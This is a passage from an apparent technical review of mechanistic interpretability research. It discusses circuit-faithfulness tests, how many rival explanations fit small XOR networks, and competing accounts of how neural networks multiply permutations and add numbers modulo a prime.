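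The last two rows partly measure how much the ablation methods' results differ, because step 3 always uses resampling. The first row is the fairest comparison, and most of its losses are small. Each prompt got three different replacements, so a task with one answer per prompt has 300 answers, and a one-point loss is only three answers. Chance could explain some misrankings of that size. But the loss was at least five points in 333 of the 2,879 misrankings in the language models and in 1,138 of the 4,787 in InterpBench.

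A worse circuit can outscore the known mechanism. In one InterpBench network, the known circuit matched the intact network on 99.89% of answers. With zero ablation, the test misranked 71.7% of comparisons between this circuit and altered ones, at an average loss of 61 points. A loss that large is possible only if the altered circuit is the worse one. With resampling, the test misranked 1.1% of these comparisons, at an average loss of 0.07 points. Across all ten networks, the average loss in comparisons with the known circuit never exceeded 0.34 points under resampling. The large failures are therefore good evidence against zero ablation on these networks, whose known circuits were already in doubt under that method.

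Scores based on resampling also misranked circuits that four automated search methods found in the language models. They misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, with average losses of 0.9 to 2.0 points. Two other scoring formulas, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, did not solve the problem, and sometimes all three formulas favoured the same worse circuit.

Geng and colleagues attribute these misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts that remain, so a circuit can score highly because it works well with the replacement values. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that were still misranked on new prompts and restored some of the same ablated signals to their normal values in both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of restorations that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the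 search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

This supports Geng and colleagues' diagnosis, but they tried up to 50 sets of restorations per pair. A useful control would count how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. Restored signals may also give a circuit information it should have computed itself, so they don't propose restoration as a new score. They concede that a circuit can match the network's answers without being the mechanism the network uses.

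### Counting the explanations that pass

Even a test that never misranks a pair could give several explanations a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues studied this by training networks small enough to search exhaustively, like the XOR network described at the start. They varied the size of the two hidden layers from two to five neurons each and searched in two directions:

- Starting from circuits, they looked for subsets of the network that give the right answers alone, then for every consistent way to read the neurons as logic gates.
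- Starting from algorithms, they listed the logical formulas for the task up to a fixed depth, then looked for every placement in the network that passes all the swap tests.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median number of circuit readings | Median number of placements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement that passed. The true number of circuit readings is higher than the search found, because it skipped circuits that keep most of the network. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off at about four gates.

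These counts exaggerate the disagreement between explanations. In another XOR network, 4 of 56 formulas passed. The two simplest were

$$\text{NOT}(A\text{ AND }B)\text{ AND }(A\text{ OR }B)$$
$$\text{NOT}\big((A\text{ AND }B)\text{ OR NOT}(A\text{ OR }B)\big)$$

These are the same method with the labels 0 and 1 swapped on the intermediate steps, and they use the same neurons. The other two formulas are also relabelled versions of each other and add only a redundant check. All 12 passing placements therefore describe the same idea, that at least one input is on but not both. They differ mainly in which of two similar neurons detects that at least one input is on.

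Other rival explanations do conflict. In the network with 159 placements, two algorithms passed. One uses the same idea, while the other checks for "A but not B" and "B but not A", so their intermediate values differ. One reason both passed is that XOR has only four inputs. This allows just 16 combinations of base and source for each swapped variable, which gives a false explanation few chances to fail.

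Larger networks can have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found structurally different circuits that implement the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different defensible analysis choices produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to check whether two circuits are versions of one mechanism. Yavuz found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

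### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One response is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation can be valuable even if a rival is equally good.

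*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, but asks researchers to state what an explanation should predict. The two ReLU formulas for XOR, for example, are equally good only if the aim is to predict answers to the four ordinary inputs.

The other response is to demand stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity, the obvious criterion, could not single out one explanation. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to give causal evidence for leaving any part out. They also recommend judging explanations by several criteria together.

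*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that anyone who wants the network's one true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. More varied interventions can help, because explanations that give the same predictions for one kind of intervention may give different predictions for another. Asking fewer questions never rules out an explanation that already fits perfectly. If several explanations still fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

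The stricter response is more practical for toy models than for large ones, because researchers can try far more of the possible interventions on a toy model. Some ties also disappear once an explanation covers the whole network, as in the earlier example with two copies of $X$.

### Checking a test before relying on it

The first check is to run the test on a network with a known mechanism, preferably one with a similar design and task. If the true explanation fails, the test is too strict or has a bug.

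Next, the researcher should try a deliberately wrong explanation. For the compiled network that tracks the share of x's, a plausible one is that it averages the marks over the whole list:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| True explanation | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Wrong explanation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A test that checks only the last position will pass the wrong explanation on every list, because the letters up to that point are the whole list. Checking every position exposes the error, and so does changing the last mark from 1 to 0. The true explanation predicts that only the last output will change, to 1/4, while the wrong one predicts that all four outputs will change.

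A researcher can also run the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights, where the proposed mechanism should be absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a p-value. If $B$ is the number of random copies and $m$ is the number that score at least as well as the trained network, then

$$p=\frac{1+m}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random-weight copies matches the trained network, $p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048. This check can expose serious problems. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, got perfect swap scores from untrained language models by allowing very flexible translations between activations and explanation. But a network that solves the task by a different method could also beat random weights, so comparison with a plausible wrong explanation is a harder test.

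The last check is to search the trained network for a rival explanation that also passes, either another algorithm or the same algorithm in different neurons. If there is one, the researcher should look for an intervention for which the two predict different results. For the two ReLU formulas for XOR, the researcher can run the network on the input (0, 0) and replace one neuron's activation with its activation from (1, 1). If the network counts the ones, replacing the first neuron's activation changes the output from 0 to 2. The replacement changes nothing if the network takes differences, because both neurons are at zero on both inputs.

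## Whether networks multiply permutations by representations or cosets

Two teams trained the same kind of network to multiply two permutations, which are ways of rearranging a row of objects. Each team was confident it had fully reverse-engineered the network, but their explanations differed. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each permutation into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that it sorts permutations into sets called cosets and uses them to rule out wrong answers.

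### Permutations, cosets and matrices

The permutation 213 rearranges three objects by swapping whatever is in the first two places, so it turns the row 1, 2, 3 into 2, 1, 3. The permutation 321 reverses the row. Multiplying two permutations means applying the right-hand one first, then the left-hand one. For 213 × 321, reversing the row gives 3, 2, 1, and swapping the first two places then gives 2, 3, 1, so the product is 231. In the opposite order the product is 312, so multiplying permutations, unlike addition, depends on the order of the inputs.

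The permutations of $n$ objects form a group called $S_n$, which means that combining two of them or undoing one always gives a permutation in the same set. Both teams worked mainly on $S_5$, which has 120 permutations and therefore 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. In $S_3$, for example, 123 and 213 form a subgroup, because they are the permutations that keep object 3 in last place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. The cosets divide the whole group into sets of equal size, and they depend on the side from which one multiplies:

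| Side | Cosets | What the members of a coset share |
|---|---|---|
| Left | {123, 213}, {132, 231}, {312, 321} | The place of object 3 |
| Right | {123, 213}, {132, 312}, {231, 321} | The object in last place |

A representation gives each permutation a matrix, chosen so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. The simplest one has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if object $j$ ends up in place $i$, and zeros elsewhere. For 213 × 321 = 231, the matrices are

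$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}}_{213}\;\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix}}_{321}=\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix}}_{231}$$

Some representations split into smaller ones, and those that don't are called irreducible. The 3 × 3 matrices above split into a part that is always 1 and a 2 × 2 part that rotates and reflects an equilateral triangle. Similarly, the 5 × 5 matrices for $S_5$ contain a 4 × 4 part called the standard representation. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations, including the standard representation and the sign representation, which assigns the number 1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number.

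Matrices also provide a way to recognise the right answer. Call the inputs $x$ and $y$ and a candidate answer $z$. One multiplies the matrix of $xy$ by the matrix that undoes $z$, then adds up the diagonal entries, a sum called the trace. If $z$ is right, the two matrices cancel and the trace is as large as possible. For the simple matrices above, the trace is just the number of places in which $xy$ and $z$ agree. With $xy=231$, the candidates score:

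| Candidate | 123 | 132 | 213 | 231 | 312 | 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

### The representation account

Chughtai and colleagues used a network with separate embeddings for the left and right inputs and a single layer of 128 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 40% of the input pairs, and it showed grokking. In their account, the embeddings look up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, where $\rho$ is an irreducible representation, the neurons multiply them to get $\rho(xy)$, and the output weights compute the trace for each candidate answer.

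The circle method for modular addition is a special case. Its matrices are 2 × 2 rotations by the angle $w_ka$, and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, twice the score in the earlier account. The new account was attractive because it covered a family of tasks with one algorithm.

The team offered four kinds of evidence from its main network:

- **Logits.** The logits had a correlation of 0.77 with the traces of the standard representation and 0.51 with those of the sign representation, and zero with the others. Together the two explained 84.8% of the variance. Using only this part of the logits cut the test loss by 70%.
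- **Weights.** The same two representations explained almost all of both embeddings and 94% of the output weights, although they cover only 17 of the 120 independent patterns that the weights could contain.
- **Neurons.** Seven neurons dealt only with the sign representation and 119 only with the standard one, while two were always off. After a change of coordinates, the team could read the matrices $\rho(xy)$ from the activations almost perfectly.
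- **Ablations.** Removing the part of the activations that matched the standard $\rho(xy)$ raised the loss from $2.4\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that matched $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ alone made no difference.

The third kind of evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the 119 standard neurons, $\rho(xy)$ explained only 11.3% of the variance. The separate inputs explained 76.7%, and the remaining 12.1% was unexplained. The ablations show that the 11.3% matters, but not how ReLU neurons produce it. Chughtai and colleagues worked this step out for the sign representation, where multiplying two signs amounts to an XOR. For larger matrices, they could only suggest a method. Their example multiplies entries that are 0, 1 or −1, but it requires each neuron to have a bias, and their hidden layer had no biases.

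The same general pattern appeared in seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each. Which representations a network learned was less predictable. Over 50 seeds on $S_5$, the sign and standard representations were the most common, and no network learned the 6 × 6 one. Networks also learned the standard representation more often than another 4 × 4 one, a difference that size alone doesn't explain.

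In an appendix, the team plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and found that the permutations clustered into the cosets of a 12-member subgroup, which hinted at the rival coset account. But the subgroup changed from run to run and the plotting method was partly random, so the team was unsure whether the clusters meant anything.

### The coset account

Stander and colleagues copied this set-up and trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. They noticed that the left input to a neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. They then checked every neuron against every subgroup ($S_5$ has 156). More than 99.2% of neurons met a loose standard for being constant on cosets, and the vast majority met a standard a million times stricter.

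Their example is a neuron that helps to decide whether the product has object 5 in first place. It receives one number from each input:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left input, by the object in first place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right input, by the place of object 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The neuron adds the two numbers and applies ReLU. Suppose the left permutation is 21345, which contributes 2. It moves whatever is in second place to first place, so the product starts with 5 only if the right permutation puts 5 in second place. This is the one case in which the two numbers cancel:

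| Right permutation | Contribution | Sum | Neuron's activation | Product | Starts with 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15342 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 51342 | Yes |
| 12345 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 21345 | No |
| 52341 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 25341 | No |

If the neuron is active, the product doesn't start with 5. If it is inactive, either the product starts with 5 or the sum was negative and ReLU set it to zero. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active when the first neuron's sum is negative, so both are inactive only when the product starts with 5.

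There are 25 combinations of an object and a place, and knowing which ones hold identifies the permutation. In this account, the network finds the answer by elimination. Networks also used other subgroups, often several at once, and every network had a few neurons for the permutation's sign.

The team tested the account with ablations on the 128 $S_5$ networks. Removing the neurons that failed the loose standard left accuracy unchanged in 126 networks and lowered it to 98% and 99% in the other two. This was a weak test because fewer than 1% of neurons failed. A stricter threshold removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and a still stricter one removed 42. Median accuracy stayed at 100% under both, although accuracy collapsed in many networks under the second. So the neurons that follow cosets most closely are enough for a typical network to keep its accuracy. Removing the same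 number of neurons at random would have shown how much of this result was due to spare capacity.

Stander and colleagues considered ablation insufficient and also changed the networks in ways for which their account made predictions:

| Change | Reasoning | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.99% | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| Swap the two embeddings | Each sorts by different cosets | 1% | 4.76 |
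| Flip the sign of the left input | The numbers no longer cancel | 0% | 22.4 |
| Flip the sign of the right input | The numbers no longer cancel | 0% | 22.4 |
| Flip both signs | The numbers still cancel | 100% | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | One neuron now detects both positive and negative sums | 100% | $3.7\times10^{-13}$ |
| Add noise averaging 1 | Sums of zero become positive | 88% | 0.029 |
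| Add noise averaging −1 | Most sums of zero stay silent | 98% | 0.0021 |

Every result agreed with the coset account. The most striking was the improvement with absolute value, which the team said the representation account did not predict.

### Two readings of the same evidence

Stander and colleagues re-examined the four kinds of evidence for the representation account. They accepted the correlation between logits and traces but explained it differently. In their view, the network counts how many cosets contain both $xy$ and the candidate. In the $S_3$ example, if each coset contains the permutations that put object $j$ in place $i$, this count is the number of places where the two permutations agree, which equals the trace. They also proved that the correlation follows for subgroups that fix one object.

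"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" reports ablation results similar to those in "A Toy Model of Universality", which fit both the representation and coset explanations. It also agrees that the weights are concentrated on a few representations, and attributes this to the cosets. But except for the sign representation, it did not find representation matrices stored in the embeddings or output weights, or neurons multiplying them.

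Much of the original evidence could not have distinguished between the two accounts. The 25 yes-or-no facts about which object is in which place, written in a grid with a row for each place, form the 5 × 5 permutation matrix of the product. A researcher can therefore find that matrix in the combined activations even if the network computed the product by elimination. The accounts differ on how the neurons produce the matrix.

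As further evidence, the coset team found that neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were merely related, even though these neurons often shared a representation. $S_5$ also has far more subgroups than irreducible representations, so the two accounts can't be restatements of each other.

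This last point is also hard to reconcile with the coset account. Sorting by cosets generally involves several representations at once, but each neuron used only one. Stander and colleagues acknowledged that they could not explain why.

### How the neurons combine

Wu and colleagues identified gaps in both accounts. Both teams had found real properties of single neurons, but neither had shown how the neurons work together to give the right answer. The representation account didn't explain how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication. The coset account required the two inputs to cancel in the right cases, but many sets of numbers do that, and some would leave other sums so close to zero that the network would make mistakes. The coset account also put few limits on the output weights and omitted the constants added to the logits, which are large in practice.

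The missing part is easiest to see in a made-up version for three objects. Give the numbers 1, 2 and 3 the scores 1, 0 and −1. There is one neuron for each combination of a place and an object. For first place and object 3, say, the neuron looks up the score of the left permutation's first number. It subtracts the score of the place where the right permutation has object 3, then applies ReLU. Its output weights penalise every candidate with object 3 in first place. For 213 × 321, the nine neurons have these activations:

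| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second place | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Third place | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The candidate 123 has object 1 in first place, object 2 in second and object 3 in third, so its penalty is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The full list is:

| Candidate | 123 | 132 | 213 | 231 | 312 | 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Whatever the inputs, only the right answer (here 231) gets no penalty. For the right answer, the two scores are equal in every place, so each difference is zero. For a wrong answer, the differences still add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. But they can't all be zero, so at least one is positive and passes through the ReLU.

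The argument works only if all the neurons use the same scores and none is missing. The neuron in the coset account is one of these for five objects, with scores 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The new claim is that the other neurons share its scores.

In general, Wu and colleagues replace places and objects with a set of points that the representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves. For $S_3$ these can be the corners of an equilateral triangle. For the standard representation of $S_5$ they are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron has a pair of points, $p$ and $q$, and a single direction $u$ gives every point its score, $u\cdot p$. Up to scale, the circuit's contribution to the logit of candidate $z$ is

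$$-\sum_{p,q}\left(p\cdot\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,q\right)\text{ReLU}(u\cdot p-u\cdot q)$$

where $x^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $x$. If $z=xy$, then $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ changes nothing, and the first factor is just $p\cdot q$. That is largest when $p$ and $q$ are the same point, which is exactly when the ReLU gives zero. A wrong candidate moves the points and so pairs large first factors with positive ReLU values. The team proved that the right answer always has the highest logit for some representations, including the standard one.

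Both earlier findings follow from this formula. Each neuron uses only one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. The permutations that leave a given point fixed form a subgroup, so a neuron's input is constant on that subgroup's cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that a single input to a single neuron must have this form if it has both properties.

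The formula may also explain why the coset team could not find stored matrices. In the three-object example, the left permutation reaches the neurons only as a rearranged list of three scores, which holds less information than a full matrix. The network compares two such lists without multiplying matrices. The penalties resemble the traces but aren't the same. For instance, 132 and 213 each agree with the right answer in one place, so their traces are equal, but their penalties are 1 and 2. This difference may be partly why traces explained only 84.8% of the variance in the original network's logits.

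The number of points each representation needs also resolves the puzzle of the two 4 × 4 representations. The standard one needs five points and so 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons. The 6 × 6 representation, which no network learned, needs 20 points and so 400 neurons, but each network had only 128. Wu and colleagues found that ranking the representations by number of points gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them, while ranking by matrix size does not.

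### Bounds on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues turned the accounts into compact proofs and applied them to their 100 networks, which they had trained on $S_5$:

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | |
| New account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| New account, the 55% of networks it fits | 91.7% | |

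Verification is faster because the inputs appear in the formula only as $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. In an idealised network, the right answer therefore leads by the same margin on every question, so checking one question is enough. Most of the remaining work is bounding how far the real network can differ from the idealised one. The times don't include working out which points and scores each network uses.

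The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The two main causes of failure correspond to the two conditions in the three-object example. In some networks, the direction $u$ varied from neuron to neuron, so the neurons did not share scores. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. The team suspects that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the neurons in modular addition approximate an integral, but it has not shown this.

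The 45 networks that the account doesn't fit still had both properties that the earlier teams reported. Each neuron used one representation and was constant on cosets. Checking for those properties would not have revealed a problem, but the failed bounds prompted the team to look closer. The account is also less successful on other groups, failing to fit 48% of networks trained on $S_4$ and 78% of those trained on $A_5$, the group of even permutations of five objects.

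The idealised coset networks gave the right answers by a positive margin, but the bound for the coset account was 0% because the allowance for differences from the real networks was larger than that margin. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor bound is not strong evidence against an account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices. They concede that some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset account may have been harsher than necessary.

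### The same interventions on a network without cosets

A result in an appendix is more damaging to the original case for cosets. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the one containing only 0. Neither gives useful cosets to sort by, so the coset account can't be true of these networks.

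The results still went in the same directions as those on $S_5$. Swapping the embeddings reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 3.9%. Flipping one sign reduced it to 0%, and flipping both left it at 99.7%. Replacing ReLU with absolute value cut the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. Noise with a mean of 1 reduced accuracy to 50%, while noise with a mean of −1 reduced it only to 83%. The effects differ in size from those on $S_5$, partly because these networks trained for less time and started with a higher loss.

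Some of this is easy to explain without cosets. As in the proof for modular addition, $\text{ReLU}(s)$ can be split into $s/2$ and $|s|/2$. In the new account, the $s/2$ halves cancel when summed over all the neurons, so only $|s|/2$ affects the answer. Flipping both signs leaves $|s|$ unchanged. Replacing ReLU with absolute value doubles the useful part, which makes correct answers more confident and lowers the loss. Any network whose $s/2$ halves cancel should therefore pass the sign-flip and absolute-value tests, whether or not it uses cosets. Swapping the embeddings should harm almost any network that multiplies permutations, because the order of the inputs matters.

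The interventions were still worth doing, since a different result would have been strong evidence against the coset account. But the actual results gave little reason to prefer it to its rivals. Even the absolute-value result, which Stander and colleagues had cited as evidence against the representation account, appears in modular addition, the task from which that account was generalised.

### What training provably learns

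These accounts all describe finished networks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied how training gets there, for any finite group. They proved that, from random starting weights, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation with probability 1. (If the representation involves complex numbers, the neuron also keeps its mirror image.)

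They also proved two facts about the weights that remain. A neuron's left, right and output weights each correspond to a matrix. Training reduces each matrix to rank one, so two directions are enough to describe it, and makes the output matrix a multiple of the product of the other two. Wu and colleagues had measured both patterns in their ReLU networks, so the proof supports their description of single neurons.

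But the theorem covers a simpler network. Its neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, which makes multiplication much easier because $(s+t)^2$ contains the product $2st$. The network trains on every question, so there are no unseen questions and no grokking to explain. The proof also uses an approximation to the loss that is accurate only while the logits are small.

How neurons come to learn a particular representation may also differ in these networks. In an experiment on $S_4$, He and colleagues found that neurons learned larger representations more often, because a larger representation starts with a larger share of the random weights. But in the ReLU networks on $S_5$, the largest representation never appeared.

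For groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, He and colleagues also proved how the neurons combine, provided that none of the group's representations is its own mirror image. The neurons spread evenly over the representations, their individual errors cancel, and the right answer gets the highest logit. For groups in which order does matter, they showed perfect accuracy only by experiment, on a group with 21 members. They list how neurons spread out in such groups as an open problem, so there is still no proof that training produces the shared scores and complete sets of pairs that the new account requires.

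## Whether networks add numbers by a clock or a pizza method

Modular addition led to a similar dispute. Nanda and colleagues had concluded that a transformer adds two numbers by adding angles on a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this method the clock and reported that some networks use a different one, the pizza. A team based mainly at McGill University later argued that both kinds of network do the same thing.

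Zhong and colleagues mainly compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. They fixed Model A's attention to always give both inputs equal weight, and gave Model B ordinary attention. Ordinary attention can multiply because it scales the information it moves by weights that also depend on the inputs. The clock method needs to multiply cosines, so they thought Model A, which lacked this ability, would have to work some other way.

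### Adding angles or averaging points

Both methods start with each number $a$ at the angle $w_ka$ on a circle. As before, the clock's score for candidate answer $c$ is

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two points. For any one answer, the midpoints of all the pairs with that sum lie on a single line through the centre of the circle. The region closest to that line is a pair of opposite slices, which gives the method its name. The score is

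$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

The midpoint's angle is half the sum of the two input angles, sometimes plus a half turn, so the network has to double it to recover the sum. It can do this without multiplying inputs, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of $x$ as $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$.

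Take $3+4$ modulo 5 again, at frequency 1. The numbers sit at 216 and 288 degrees, and the clock puts their sum at 144 degrees, where the number 2 sits. In the pizza method, the midpoint is $(-0.25,-0.769)$, and absolute values turn it into a new point:

$$|-0.25|-|-0.769|=-0.519$$
$$\frac{|-0.25-0.769|-|-0.25+0.769|}{\sqrt2}=0.354$$

The point $(-0.519, 0.354)$ lies at about 146 degrees, close to the 2. Comparing it with each candidate gives the last row here:

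| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock formula | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1.000 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| Pizza formula | −0.655 | 0.250 | 0.809 | 0.250 | −0.655 |
| Pizza using absolute values | −0.519 | 0.176 | 0.628 | 0.212 | −0.497 |

All three choose 2. Real networks approximate the pizza formula more closely by using more neurons. In one network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons that together approximate the formula for a single circle.

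The two formulas differ in how much the score of the right answer depends on the inputs. These sums all equal 2 modulo 5:

| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.809 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.309 |

The pizza method is weakest when the inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. Using several circles can compensate for this, since two numbers opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in Model A's embedding, its overall accuracy was 32.8%, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, its overall accuracy was 91.4%. Model B was 100% accurate with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

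### Two measures for telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues turned these observations into two measures.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings, using the average cosine similarity between its gradients with respect to each. Model A scored 0.99 and Model B scored 0.33. A network that receives only the sum of the two embeddings must score 1, whatever it computes from that sum, so Model A's design nearly guarantees its score.

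Distance irrelevance looks at the right answer's logit:

$$\frac{\text{average spread among pairs with the same difference }a-b}{\text{spread among all pairs}}$$

Spread here means standard deviation. The score is low if the difference largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula requires. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. A perfect clock gives all its right answers the same logit, so both spreads are zero and the score is undefined. A real clock network's score therefore depends on its imperfections.

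They also compared the formulas directly. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in Model A's logits and the clock formula explained about 75%. The 75% is weak evidence for the clock formula because the two formulas produce similar logits. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that the other formula explained 81% of the variance. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula on Model A might have accepted it.

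Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention set at different points between fixed and fully learned. Networks closer to fixed attention usually resembled the pizza method and those closer to learned attention usually resembled the clock method, with a fairly sharp change in between. Wider networks kept the pizza pattern at settings closer to learned attention. After several tries at a width of 1,024, the team found a pizza network with fully learned attention, which scored 0.156 on distance irrelevance. In another network with learned attention, the pizza pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

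The team defined the pizza method by the pattern in a network's logits, not by its circuit. They proved that any weighted sum of the inputs' cosines and sines that uses the same weights for both inputs contains the factor $\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)$. Many circuits can therefore produce the same pattern.

### One strategy for both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* studied both kinds of transformer, along with plain networks without attention, and described them all as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, a number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, if the first remainder is 2, the number is 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, and of these only 14 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5.

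Since 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors this way, but a neuron with frequency 15 does something similar. Moving from $a$ to $a+4$ takes it just over one full turn ($60/59$) round the circle, so it responds almost identically to 12, 16 and 20. The paper calls such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency favours a different set of candidates, and the right answer is the one they all favour. The paper argues that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and reports this pattern in networks with moduli into the thousands.

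The more important finding for this dispute concerns the first layer of neurons. Before ReLU, most of them receive something close to

$$\cos(w_ka+\phi_L)+\cos(w_kb+\phi_R)$$

The paper calls these simple neurons. Their formula has one wave for each input, and the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ the neuron responds to most. The formula does not multiply the two waves, whereas the formulas Nanda and colleagues had used to describe neurons included products.

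To test this, the researchers replaced neurons with their fitted formulas. They tried many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with ten seeds each, and accuracy stayed at 100% in most settings. These included one-layer transformers with learned attention, where, under the clock account, attention should already have done the multiplication. In deeper transformers, however, the formulas for later layers needed terms in $a+b$.

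The later researchers also explained some networks that Zhong and colleagues had set aside. Only 34% of Zhong's one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clean circles, and Zhong's team thought others might use non-circular methods. The later researchers reproduced the looping curves by plotting two embedding directions with different frequencies. Two directions with the same frequency produced a circle.

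Even so, the paper described pizza and clock circuits as "very different" in their details. What they shared was the overall strategy.

### Studying all the neurons of one frequency together

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made the stronger claim that the two kinds of transformer also have equivalent internal representations. Their method was:

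1. Record what each first-layer neuron receives before ReLU for all 3,481 input pairs.
2. Find each neuron's main frequency with a Fourier transform.
3. Put all the neurons with the same frequency into one table, with a row for each input pair and a column for each neuron.
4. Use principal component analysis to find how many independent patterns the table contains and how much of its variance each one explains.

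For simple neurons, they proved that only two outcomes are possible. Write $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for the angles of the inputs. If a neuron's two phases are equal, with $\phi_L=\phi_R=\phi$, it receives

$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi-(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

Only the numbers in brackets depend on the inputs, and they are the same for every neuron in the group, so the table contains just two patterns. Together these patterns give the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. The sums for all input pairs fill a disc when plotted.

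If the phases differ, the table needs four patterns: $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$. The resulting points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A clock would have $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)$ and $\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)$, which form a circle, but simple neurons contain neither term.

The researchers then downloaded Model A and Model B, which Zhong and colleagues had released, and analysed one group of neurons from each. They compared both models with two plain networks whose first step is known. One network adds the two embeddings, and the other joins them end to end so that each neuron can treat them separately.

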